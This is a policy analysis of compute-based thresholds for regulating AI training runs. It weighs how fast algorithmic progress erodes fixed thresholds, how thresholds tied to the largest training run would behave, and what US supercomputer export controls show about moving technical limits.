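Scher and colleagues rely instead on restricting research and setting a low initial limit of 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, used 3 × 10^24, and they set the limit below that partly to leave a buffer against algorithmic progress. If efficiency improved threefold a year, that buffer would last about a year.

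### Why a ceiling needs to fall, and where it ends up

A reporting rule works better with an outdated threshold than a ban does. As long as the leading developers keep training larger models, they stay above the threshold and have to report to the government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10^26 threshold as intended to rise, so that it affects only a few systems. A ban stops training runs from growing past a ceiling, so developers who want more capable models have to find ways to build them below it.

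Mistakes under a ceiling are also harder to undo. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few, and that the parameters of the top open-weight models fit into about one terabyte. A government could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove to its rivals that no copies remained. The treaty's inspectors would then have to monitor small clusters that run models, which is much harder than monitoring training.

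A compute ceiling may slow algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to develop and test new algorithms. A schedule based on the rate of progress before the ban might therefore lower the threshold too fast, which is a reason to measure progress. The inspectors could take their measurements from the smaller runs that the MIRI draft allows under monitoring.

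Even if progress is slower, the threshold eventually falls to a level that ordinary hardware can reach. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so a home computer running for a year could perform roughly 3 × 10^21 to 10^22 operations if it had enough memory. A threshold that started at 10^24 and fell threefold a year would reach that range in four to five years, and one that started at 10^26 and halved every eight months would take nine or ten years.

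Each reduction in the threshold would make it harder to enforce, because smaller clusters are harder for inspectors to find. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, a training run that needs 10,000 H100s would need only about 1,000 two years later, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite hard to find. At the speeds they assume, 100 H100s perform about 8 × 10^23 operations in three months, so their proposed ceiling of 10^24 already starts close to the limit of what inspectors can reliably detect.

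## Can algorithmic progress be measured well enough to set a legal threshold?

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress indirectly. They know roughly how much compute went into a model and how well it scores on tests, and they attribute any improvement that the extra compute doesn't explain to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that economists measure productivity growth the same way. Any error in the compute figures, the scores or the assumed link between them ends up in the estimate of progress.

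### How researchers estimate the rate

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a test score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and draw a line through those models. If the first took 2 × 10^25 operations and another took 2 × 10^23 two years later, the compute requirement fell 100-fold, or tenfold a year. Such lines are often based on a handful of models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives an extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute, which works out to a 240-million-fold gain per year.

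The other method fits an equation to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a known relationship:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, and E is the error that no amount of training removes. Ho and colleagues model progress by multiplying N by e^(at) and D by e^(bt) after t years, so that each parameter and each token counts for more every year. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up, and the compute needed for a given error halves every ln 2 ÷ (a + b) years.

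They fitted this equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Scharre used the 8.4-month figure. When they pooled the ten versions of the equation that predicted best, the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months. They also warn that the method can't give reliable rates over short periods, which is a problem for a threshold that changes every year.

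*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses newer data, combining 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra compute adds when the methods stay the same, and attributes the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods and data. Its central estimate is a sixfold gain a year, but the three families separately gave gains of 4, 5 and 20 times. The authors distrust the highest figure, from Llama 3.1, but had no strong reason to exclude it. An agency using this method would have to decide whether to include it, and that decision could change the next year's threshold fivefold.

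The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which fits trend lines to models released between 2023 and 2025. The median gain across capability levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Gains at individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, which a critic in the comments took as a sign that the method is unreliable. The author replied that the exact number is doubtful but that progress is clearly much faster than threefold a year. The critic forecast a gain of about 13-fold on the same measure over the following year, which the author also thought quite likely.

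Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article and was a joint first author of the 2024 study, gives a personal best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. In the same month, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gave a range of 2-fold to 6-fold, citing a study from 2024. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that existing estimates of this rate differ by an order of magnitude, more than for any other input to a model of automated AI research.

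### What the interval does to a threshold

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with an interval from 5 to 14 months. Over four years, a threshold that followed this estimate would be divided by 64, compared with about 780 for a 5-month halving and about 11 for a 14-month halving. A threshold that began at 10^26 operations could end anywhere between 1.3 × 10^23 and 9.3 × 10^24. Whether it covered a start-up planning a run of 10^24 operations would depend on which rate was used.

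The later estimates leave even more room. The table applies each of them to a threshold of 10^26 for four years.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Interval | Threshold after four years | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, as published | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3× (95%) | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 to 9.3 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, with updated data | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) | 1.2 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^18 to 2.0 × 10^25 |
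| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 1–50× (across model families) | 7.7 × 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^19 to 10^26 |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20× | 2–200× (80%) | 6.3 × 10^20 | 6.3 × 10^16 to 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Anson Ho, personal best guess | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^19 to 6.3 × 10^24 |

An agency would measure progress again each year rather than extrapolate over four years, so random errors would partly cancel out. But errors from a biased method would compound. An index that overstates every year's gain by half would leave the threshold five times too low after four years.

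Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, gives some reason to suspect such a bias. Companies decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. Suppose one company has methods good enough to lead with a modest amount of data, while a weaker rival needs a huge amount to keep up. When the two are compared, extra data seems to achieve little, so the equation overstates how much of the general improvement came from algorithms. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the equation understates algorithms' share.

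Experiments that held the algorithms fixed found that β, the exponent for how much extra data helps, was about nine times as large as Ho and colleagues had estimated. As a first pass, Whitfill infers that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, but notes that the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. If the whole rate were that far off, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months, and the threshold should fall by only about a third in four years.

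### Progress at what?

The rate also depends on the task. Ho and colleagues cite a halving time of about 9 months for image recognition, and 5 to 18 months for the amount of practice that game-playing and robot-control systems need. Within a task, it depends on the target score. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, better algorithms look unimportant when the target is easy, because early models soon reach it with more compute, but they seem to account for nearly all of the gain when the target is hard.

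The measured rate of progress also depends on which older model is used as the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of ever larger models that all use the same improved transformer. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, an older type of network, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs widens with scale. But it doesn't grow at all relative to an ordinary transformer, because the improved one is twice as efficient at every scale. After four years, a threshold indexed to the LSTM baseline would have fallen to about a seventh of its original level, while one indexed to the ordinary transformer would not have changed.

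Careful drafting can settle part of the measurement problem. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) distinguishes between the extra compute that old methods would need to match new models and the compute that new methods save in matching old ones. The two measures can give different results, and a threshold tied to a fixed capability needs the second. The law would also have to specify a compute scale, because the gain depends on it. The 3,360-fold gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* applies at the compute frontier, but at 10^16 operations the gain over about a decade may have been only 20-fold.

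Similar estimates of algorithmic progress may not measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists halving times of 8 months for pre-training, 6 months from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 7½ months from the falling prices of open models.

Tests also stop distinguishing between models once most score close to 100%, and most AI benchmarks reach that point within months or years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets round this by linking old tests to new ones through models that have taken both. But the paper acknowledges that splitting one test into two similar ones would double its weight, and that the newest tests probably look harder than they are because few models do well on them. An agency would need rules for adding, weighting and retiring tests, and each change could move the threshold.

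### Gains that a training count misses

Distillation can make a model seem far more efficient than it is, because its training compute is usually counted without the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. Anson Ho cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. An index that included such models would record a gain of over thirtyfold, even though a developer starting from nothing would still need the compute to train the larger model.

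*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out for this reason. A legal index that did the same would keep the threshold too high to cover even dangerous distilled models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* suggests that regulators allow for a saving of up to tenfold when they count the compute of models built from other models. That seems better than lowering the threshold for everyone, because it affects only developers who build models this way.

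The computation a model uses when it runs also distorts the index. The same paper estimates that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation can replace about 99% of its training compute. A tester who allows that much computation will therefore find that models need far less training to reach the reference capability. The agency would have to set a limit for each test, and a low limit would hide what a well-funded attacker could get the model to do.

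Existing estimates also don't fully capture post-training, the stage that turns a language model into a "reasoning" model. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, on some benchmarks reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer. But companies publish too little about how much compute they use for post-training for outsiders to estimate a trend. The 8-month figure covers only pre-training, so an index based on it would probably lower the threshold too slowly, unless Whitfill is right about the size of the bias.

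### Secrecy, revision and influence

Companies also keep the total training compute of many leading models secret. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* left out models without good compute estimates, including OpenAI's o1, which may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If it did, leaving it out set the starting compute for that level too high and made the later fall look too fast. If the missing models are recent and efficient, leaving them out makes the fall look too slow.

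Even published estimates change. Whitfill found a bug in Ho and colleagues' code, but it made little difference. Their interval was roughly 2-fold to 6-fold a year, and updated data then widened it to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives two figures for the gain over the same period, 6,930-fold in its abstract and 3,360-fold in its discussion.

An agency that had used a threefold annual rate for four years and then accepted Anson Ho's tenfold rate for the whole period would have to lower the threshold from 1.2 × 10^24 to 10^22. If the law let the threshold fall by at most half each year, the correction alone would take seven years. Other revisions would raise the threshold, and the law would have to specify whether developers who had already filed reports and paid for tests could then stop reporting and testing. Statistical agencies handle revisions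 by announcing the dates and publishing their method, but revising a threshold also changes who is breaking the law.

Regulated companies would have reasons to influence the measured rate of progress. A company just below the threshold benefits if measured progress is slow, and it could delay publishing an efficient model or overstate the compute it used. A large company that is covered anyway might prefer the threshold to fall faster so that it also covers smaller rivals. Developers already tune models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is even if no one is trying to influence the threshold. A few models can also change the estimate substantially. In the MIRI post, removing just Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 lowered the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold, though the median stayed at 16-fold.

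### What an official index could support

One way to avoid an index is to make each developer do the measuring. A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047, a bill the Governor later vetoed, covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, judged by common benchmarks. Under this test, two developers with the same model could reach different answers about whether the law applied. Legislators later replaced the test with a plain number. Heim and Koessler think compute adjusted for efficiency tracks risk better than raw compute, but is much harder to measure and therefore unsuitable for a first filter.

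A public agency could instead run experiments, as Whitfill suggests, to correct the bias. It would train models of several sizes with the base year's methods and with current ones, then compare how much compute each needed to reach the same performance. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000, so a government could afford even a hundred of them. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* stopped at about 10^18 operations. The agency would still have to extrapolate a thousandfold from 10^23 to 10^26, and it could test only the methods it knew about.

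The agency would need confidential reports to account for the secret methods. Developers could give it their compute figures and test results, and it would publish only the index. (Adopting a private group's index instead raises other legal problems.) But if the duty to report started at the threshold, the agency would miss models that reach the reference capability with less compute, which are the most useful evidence because they show that the threshold is too high. It would need data from some way below the threshold, at least from developers whose models score well on public tests.

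Averaging the index over several years would stop one unusual model from moving the threshold sharply, but it would also make the threshold respond more slowly to real jumps. A faster response leads to false alarms. In simulations, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* detected a doubling in the pace of capability growth within two or three months, but it also reported a speed-up in 38% of cases without one.

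The agency could also use one end of Anson Ho's interval rather than the middle. A legislature worried mainly about missing dangerous models would choose the fast end, but at 50-fold a year, the threshold would within four years cover runs too small for any agency to supervise. Only the slow end, twofold a year, is practical. After four years it would lower the threshold to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 625 times too high if Ho's best guess is right.

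The slowest rate in each of the table's intervals is between no gain and a twofold gain a year, although the central estimates range from about 3-fold to 20-fold. A legislature willing to let the threshold fall that slowly could write an annual halving into the law, and no agency would have to calculate, revise or defend an index.

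## How would a threshold tied to the largest training run work?

A frontier-relative threshold doesn't depend on any estimate of algorithmic progress. The agency finds out how much compute the largest known training run used and divides by a chosen factor, usually ten:

threshold = largest known training run ÷ 10

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. A threshold at one-tenth of that would be 5 × 10^25, between the European threshold and the American ones. If California adopted the rule using this figure, its threshold would fall by half, from 10^26. If it used EconoTimes' figure of roughly 10^27 for the leading models, its threshold would stay at about 10^26.

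### What the law has to specify

The fraction used to set the threshold matters most when developers differ in efficiency. GPT-5, which roughly matched Grok 4, took only about 10^26 operations to train. A threshold at one tenth of Grok 4's compute covers GPT-5, but one at a third does not.

The law also has to count operations the same way for the largest run and the model compared with it. Epoch AI's figures include pre-training and fine-tuning, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, so they would not suit a law that counted only pre-training.

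It is harder to decide how to treat unreleased models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a rule built on that definition would not count a huge internal model until its release. If unreleased models did count, a model that nobody outside the company can use could raise the threshold for everyone else.

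A training run could begin under one threshold and end under another. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) takes 100 days as the current length of the largest runs, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, suggests updating the threshold every three months. The law should probably apply the threshold in force when training begins. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pre-training, and that date could also determine which threshold applies.

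### How many models it would cover

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) suggests that a threshold tied to the largest training run may keep the number of regulated models manageable. The evidence for this comes largely from Kumar and Manning's April 2025 forecast.

They began with Epoch AI's database of notable models, which covers models that are highly cited, widely used, expensive to train, historically important or the best at some task. They used 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because the records looked incomplete. Training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while a separate forecast put future growth in all AI computation at 3.4-fold a year. They averaged the two rates, giving the forecast three times as much weight, and got 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of all AI computation would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30%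 in 2027 and 2028.

Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the historical data, a simple equation described the division well:

A = m^k

Here m is a model's size as a fraction of the year's largest, and A is the share of all training compute that goes to models of that size or smaller. If k is 1, models less than a tenth the size of the largest get 10% of the compute and the rest get 90%. Kumar and Manning let k vary between 0.9 and 1.1, and let the largest run take between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute. They ran the program 1,000 times, each time drawing models of suitable sizes until the compute ran out.

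The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27, total by year's end | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

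The last row counts new models in each year, while the other rows are cumulative, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. The medians still imply about 34 new models above 10^26 in 2028, more than twice the 15 within a factor of ten of the largest run, and the gap grows every year. Counting models within half an order of magnitude of the largest run gave 6 to 8 new models a year, and counting those within one and a half orders gave 20 to 24.

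The steady count follows mostly from an assumption. Suppose developers spend T operations on training in a year and the largest run takes a share s of them. Models within a factor of ten of it get about 0.9T, and a typical one uses sT ÷ √10. The number of such models is therefore roughly

0.9T ÷ (sT ÷ √10) ≈ 2.8 ÷ s

Total training compute cancels out, so its growth has no effect on the count. The count depends on how large a share of that compute one developer puts into the largest run. If the largest run takes half of all training compute, the rule covers about six models a year, and if it takes 5%, about 57. Kumar and Manning drew the share from the same range in every forecast year, so they got roughly the same count each year. For 2024 they used an actual model, GPT-4o, as the largest, and it took only about 10% of the compute. The median count for that year was 31, twice the median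 for later years.

Epoch AI's forecast treats the number of models near the frontier as an input. In its median scenario, 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the largest run's training compute, but the other two scenarios have 3 and 56. A regulator that hired staff for 15 models a year could have far too many or far too few.

### Testing the forecast

Kumar and Manning checked their method by using it to estimate how many models in each year from 2020 to 2023 were within a factor of ten of the largest. Every actual count fell within the method's 90% interval, but the intervals were wide. For 2021, the median estimate was 9 and the interval was 5 to 34, while the actual count was 19. The actual counts over the four years were 7, 19, 16 and 11, which varied more than the median estimates. Kumar and Manning had also based the method's settings partly on those same years, so the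 check was easier to pass than a real forecast would be.

The database leaves out many smaller models, so the counts above fixed thresholds are probably too low, especially for thresholds far below the frontier. The results also depend on the settings. With equal weight on the two growth rates, the median count above 10^25 at the end of 2028 rises from 165 to 195. If smaller models get a much larger share of the compute, it rises to 359.

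The forecasts also don't show how many models a particular law would regulate. That number could be lower than forecast because some Chinese models are never sold in Europe or America, the AI Act may not cover image and video generators, and companies might keep a model off a market to avoid the rules. It could be higher if the law also covers companies that modify someone else's model.

Epoch AI expects faster growth. Its median forecast is about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2026, 30 at the start of 2027 and 80 at the start of 2028, compared with Kumar and Manning's median of 47 at the end of 2027. Epoch AI counts a base model and the versions post-trained from it as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 count once. A law that counted each version separately would cover more models.

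Actual counts are harder to find. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations had 33 entries in mid-2025, and Epoch could not confidently rule out 22 other models. That fits Kumar and Manning's forecast of 32 to 64 by the end of that year. Only two entries, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26, and eight had no estimate.

The forecasts for the end of 2026 are about 77 models above 10^25 FLOP and 24 to 30 above 10^26. The mid-2025 list is too old to test these forecasts. The forecast of up to five models above 10^27 is consistent with both Epoch AI's figure for the largest known run and EconoTimes' higher figure for the leading models.

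### What one large run does to everyone else

A threshold tied to the largest training run could move abruptly. Before Grok 3's release in February 2025, the largest model on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25 operations. Grok 3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, so a threshold at one tenth of the largest run would have jumped from 5.0 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25 at the next update.

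All 25 listed models with a compute estimate are above the old threshold, but 19 are below the new one. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would no longer have been covered because xAI had trained a larger model, even though their parameters and any risks they posed had not changed.

A company is unlikely to cause such a jump just to escape regulation. To raise the threshold from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, it would need a run of 5 × 10^27 operations. On Heim and Koessler's estimates, that run would cost about $1.75 billion today, far more than complying with any reporting duty. It would exempt the company's own smaller models, but it would also exempt its rivals, which the company is unlikely to want. Companies do spend such sums to build better models, though, and those runs would raise the threshold just as much. A leading company that wants its rivals to stay regulated has a reason to understate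 its largest run or delay disclosing it.

### Secret, stalled and foreign runs

An agency that relied on public estimates of the largest run's compute would be basing its threshold on a very uncertain number. Our World in Data lists three grades for Epoch AI's compute figures, with 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. If the largest run had the middle grade and a central estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the 90% interval for a threshold set at a tenth of that run would be 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

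If the agency misses a secret training run, the threshold stays lower than it should be under the formula and covers more models. This errs on the side of caution but burdens smaller developers. Mandatory confidential reports would give the agency better figures. The AI Act already requires providers to notify the Commission once they know that a model will cross the threshold, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. But if the agency then published a threshold equal to one tenth of the largest run, anyone could multiply by ten to learn the confidential size of that run. Rounding the threshold would hide the exact figure but make the threshold less accurate.

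The largest run can also stop growing. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the record would have risen from Grok 3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to about 8 × 10^27 by now. But Epoch AI's largest known run is only 9% above Grok 3, and EconoTimes' figure is little more than double Grok 3's.

Growth in the largest training runs has slowed partly because companies have put computation into experiments and better training methods, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Growth may slow further. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase in compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and runs may stop getting longer around 2027, though developers could respond by using more chips.

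When the largest training run stops growing, a frontier-relative threshold stops rising. More developers then cross it each year, which the rule was supposed to prevent. The threshold may also miss the models that are improving fastest. If developers get most of their gains from post-training and the law counts only pre-training, a model can become far more capable without coming any closer to the threshold. Counting all training compute would only partly solve this, since some post-training methods use little compute.

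The rule must also specify whether foreign runs count. If they do, a Chinese company's announcement of a run of 10^28 operations would raise an American threshold to 10^27, even if the announcement was false and the model never reached the American market. If only domestic developers count, the threshold depends on how strong the domestic industry is. The largest run by a European developer on Epoch AI's list, for Mistral Large 2, used 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so a purely European rule would have set the threshold at 2.1 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the AI Act's number. A sensible compromise is to count a foreign run only if its developer sells in the jurisdiction and has given the regulator records that it can check.

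### Possible repairs

An agency could base the threshold on several runs instead of one, counting at most one from each developer so that a single company can't fill every place. Just before Grok 3, the three largest on Epoch AI's list were Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 each. Grok 3 then displaced one of the two smaller models. The table shows the threshold at one tenth of each measure. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three figures.

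| Measure | Before Grok 3 | After Grok 3 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 5.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 9.2-fold |
| Average of the top three | 4.2 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 4.3-fold |
| Geometric mean of the top three | 4.2 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 | 2.3-fold |
| Middle run of the top three | 3.8 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 1.3-fold |

With an ordinary average, one huge run can still more than quadruple the threshold. The median works much better because one developer can raise it only as far as the previous record, and GPT-4o would have stayed covered. Using the median also reduces the harm from a false announcement by one company. However, the agency would need reliable figures from more companies, and the threshold would still rise quickly if two of them scaled up together.

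Another fix is to keep a model covered permanently once the rule has covered it. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) applies its "frontier model" label this way. A model gets the label if it was in the top ten by training compute when it was released, and keeps it even if later models push it out of the top ten. Another version of the definition uses the top five.

Permanent coverage would have kept GPT-4o in the rules after Grok 3, but a rival's identical model trained a few months later could have been exempt. The number of covered models would also grow. Kumar and Manning's medians for 2025 to 2028 add up to about 60, not very far below the 81 they expect above a fixed threshold of 10^26, although developers would withdraw some of the older models. Heim and Koessler think regulators should be able to lift precautionary measures that turn out to be unnecessary. A developer could therefore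 apply to have a model released from the rules based on its own test results.

A legislature worried mainly about the regulator's workload could drop the ratio and cover a set number of developers. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers. If the law covered the ten with the largest known runs, the threshold would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and a run ten times the size of Grok 3 would not change it. But Huawei and Saudi Aramco tie for tenth place at that figure, and the estimates are too rough to separate them. The law could also begin to cover the company in eleventh place because a competitor closed down, and it would still cover only ten developers even if thirty could build dangerous models.

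The last repair is a backstop, an absolute level that never rises. For example, every model above 10^26 operations would stay covered however far ahead the leaders got. But if the same duties apply at both levels, the frontier-relative threshold has no effect once the largest run passes 10^27, because one tenth of that run, the relative threshold, is then above the backstop. On EconoTimes' figure, the leading models are already at about 10^27.

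The backstop therefore has to impose lighter duties than the frontier-relative threshold. Under Kumar and Manning's median estimates, 81 models would have crossed the backstop by the end of 2028, while about 15 new models a year would take on the full duties. The legislature would still need a way to lower the backstop as methods improved.

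## What happened when export controls used moving technical thresholds?

The United States has used technical thresholds to control exports for decades and has had to move them repeatedly. This is the closest practical precedent for AI laws, but export controls serve a different purpose. They keep a product from a rival, so they become pointless once the rival can get the product elsewhere. A safety law doesn't lose its purpose in the same way, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when similar ones are on sale.

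### Supercomputers, 1992 to 2006

In the 1990s the Commerce Department rated computers' speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export the fastest ones. The government worried that foreign militaries would use them, for example, to simulate nuclear tests. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, traces how the threshold rose. From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers by risk, and most of the argument was about tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

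| Announced | Threshold (MTOPS) | Exports covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports generally |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |

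The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, but very unevenly. For civilian buyers in tier 3, it stayed at 7,000 for nearly four years and then rose 27-fold in two and a half years.

Each threshold went out of date because ordinary computers caught up with it. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, says President Clinton's administration chose 28,000 MTOPS because it was slightly above the 26,000 rating of eight-processor computers, which manufacturers expected to be widely available within about six months. About five months later, the administration announced a threshold of 85,000. President Bush's administration then raised it to 190,000, reportedly because a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips had that rating. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the speed that had defined a high-performance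 computer in 1992.

Congress made the threshold harder to move. Under a defence act for 1998, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Four departments then had ten days to object, and an objection meant the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise this notification level, but the change took effect only six months after Congress received a report justifying it. Removing a country from tier 3 required 120 days' notice until October 2000, when Congress cut the period to 60 days. By early 2001 the Commerce Department was also applying a 60-day wait to changes in the notification level, according to *High Performance Computer Export*, a guidance page for exporters.

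The licensing threshold had no such waiting period, so it rose before the notification threshold did. From August 2000, a company could sell a 20,000-MTOPS computer to China without applying for a licence, but it still had to notify the government first, because the notification level was 12,500. After the six-month wait, that level rose to 28,000 on 28 February 2001, according to the *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002). The next increase replaced it 20 days later, on 20 March.

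Outdated thresholds also wasted the government's time. The 1998 act required officials to inspect computers after they were delivered to tier 3 countries. In January 2002 about 700 of these inspections were overdue, and some were for computers that were no longer advanced enough to need a licence.

The President's reports to Congress were supposed to prevent careless increases. Each had to state whether foreign suppliers sold comparable computers, list every potential military use at the new level and assess the effect on national security. GAO found that the August 2000 report mentioned 22 military uses, although a government-sponsored study had identified 172 that ran on computers up to the new threshold. The report didn't assess how any of the 22 would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis of the increase to 190,000, which the administration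 had justified mainly by the availability of such computers. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the next report was also incomplete.

In practice, the threshold followed the computer market. That was partly reasonable, since a licence requirement can't stop anyone from getting a machine that is on sale everywhere. But widely available computers can still be dangerous, so a government that raises the threshold for this reason may still need another way to deal with the danger. A frontier-relative threshold for AI can also rise while the systems it no longer covers remain dangerous.

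### How the measure itself failed

Raising the threshold couldn't fix the main problem, which was that MTOPS rated one machine at a time, while buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. By May 1999, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold that Clinton announced the following year. GAO's report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

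The control may still have had some effect. Officials at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate calculations and move the data by hand.

MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single computer's performance. It depended mostly on the processor's clock speed and left out the time needed to fetch data from memory and the speed of the connections inside the machine. In December 1997, a group of officials, manufacturers and academics found that the real performance of delivered systems could differ from the rating by a factor of two. They expected the gap to grow as designs changed.

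As early as 1995, a study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. By 2001 GAO, a group of experts at a Washington think tank and the Pentagon's scientific advisers all wanted to drop it. Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls on these computers, but the 1998 act required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing those requirements.

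Supporters of MTOPS argued that everyone knew how to use it and that an imperfect measure was better than none. The think tank's experts agreed that there was no adequate replacement, but concluded that the controls should be abolished. In February 2006 the President adopted a new formula based on "weighted teraflops". It still rated computers by their speed, so critics could make the same complaint about it.

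AI laws that count training compute could have the same problem. If developers get more of their improvements from distillation, or from computation during use, an agency allowed to change only the number will be unable to fix the measure. The MTOPS case suggests giving someone the power to replace the measure before it fails, since replacing MTOPS took more than ten years from the first official study.

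### The AI Diffusion Rule

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the first US export control to apply a compute threshold to AI models themselves. It was issued in January 2025 by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The bureau could issue the rule without consulting the public first because export controls are exempt from the usual rulemaking procedure.

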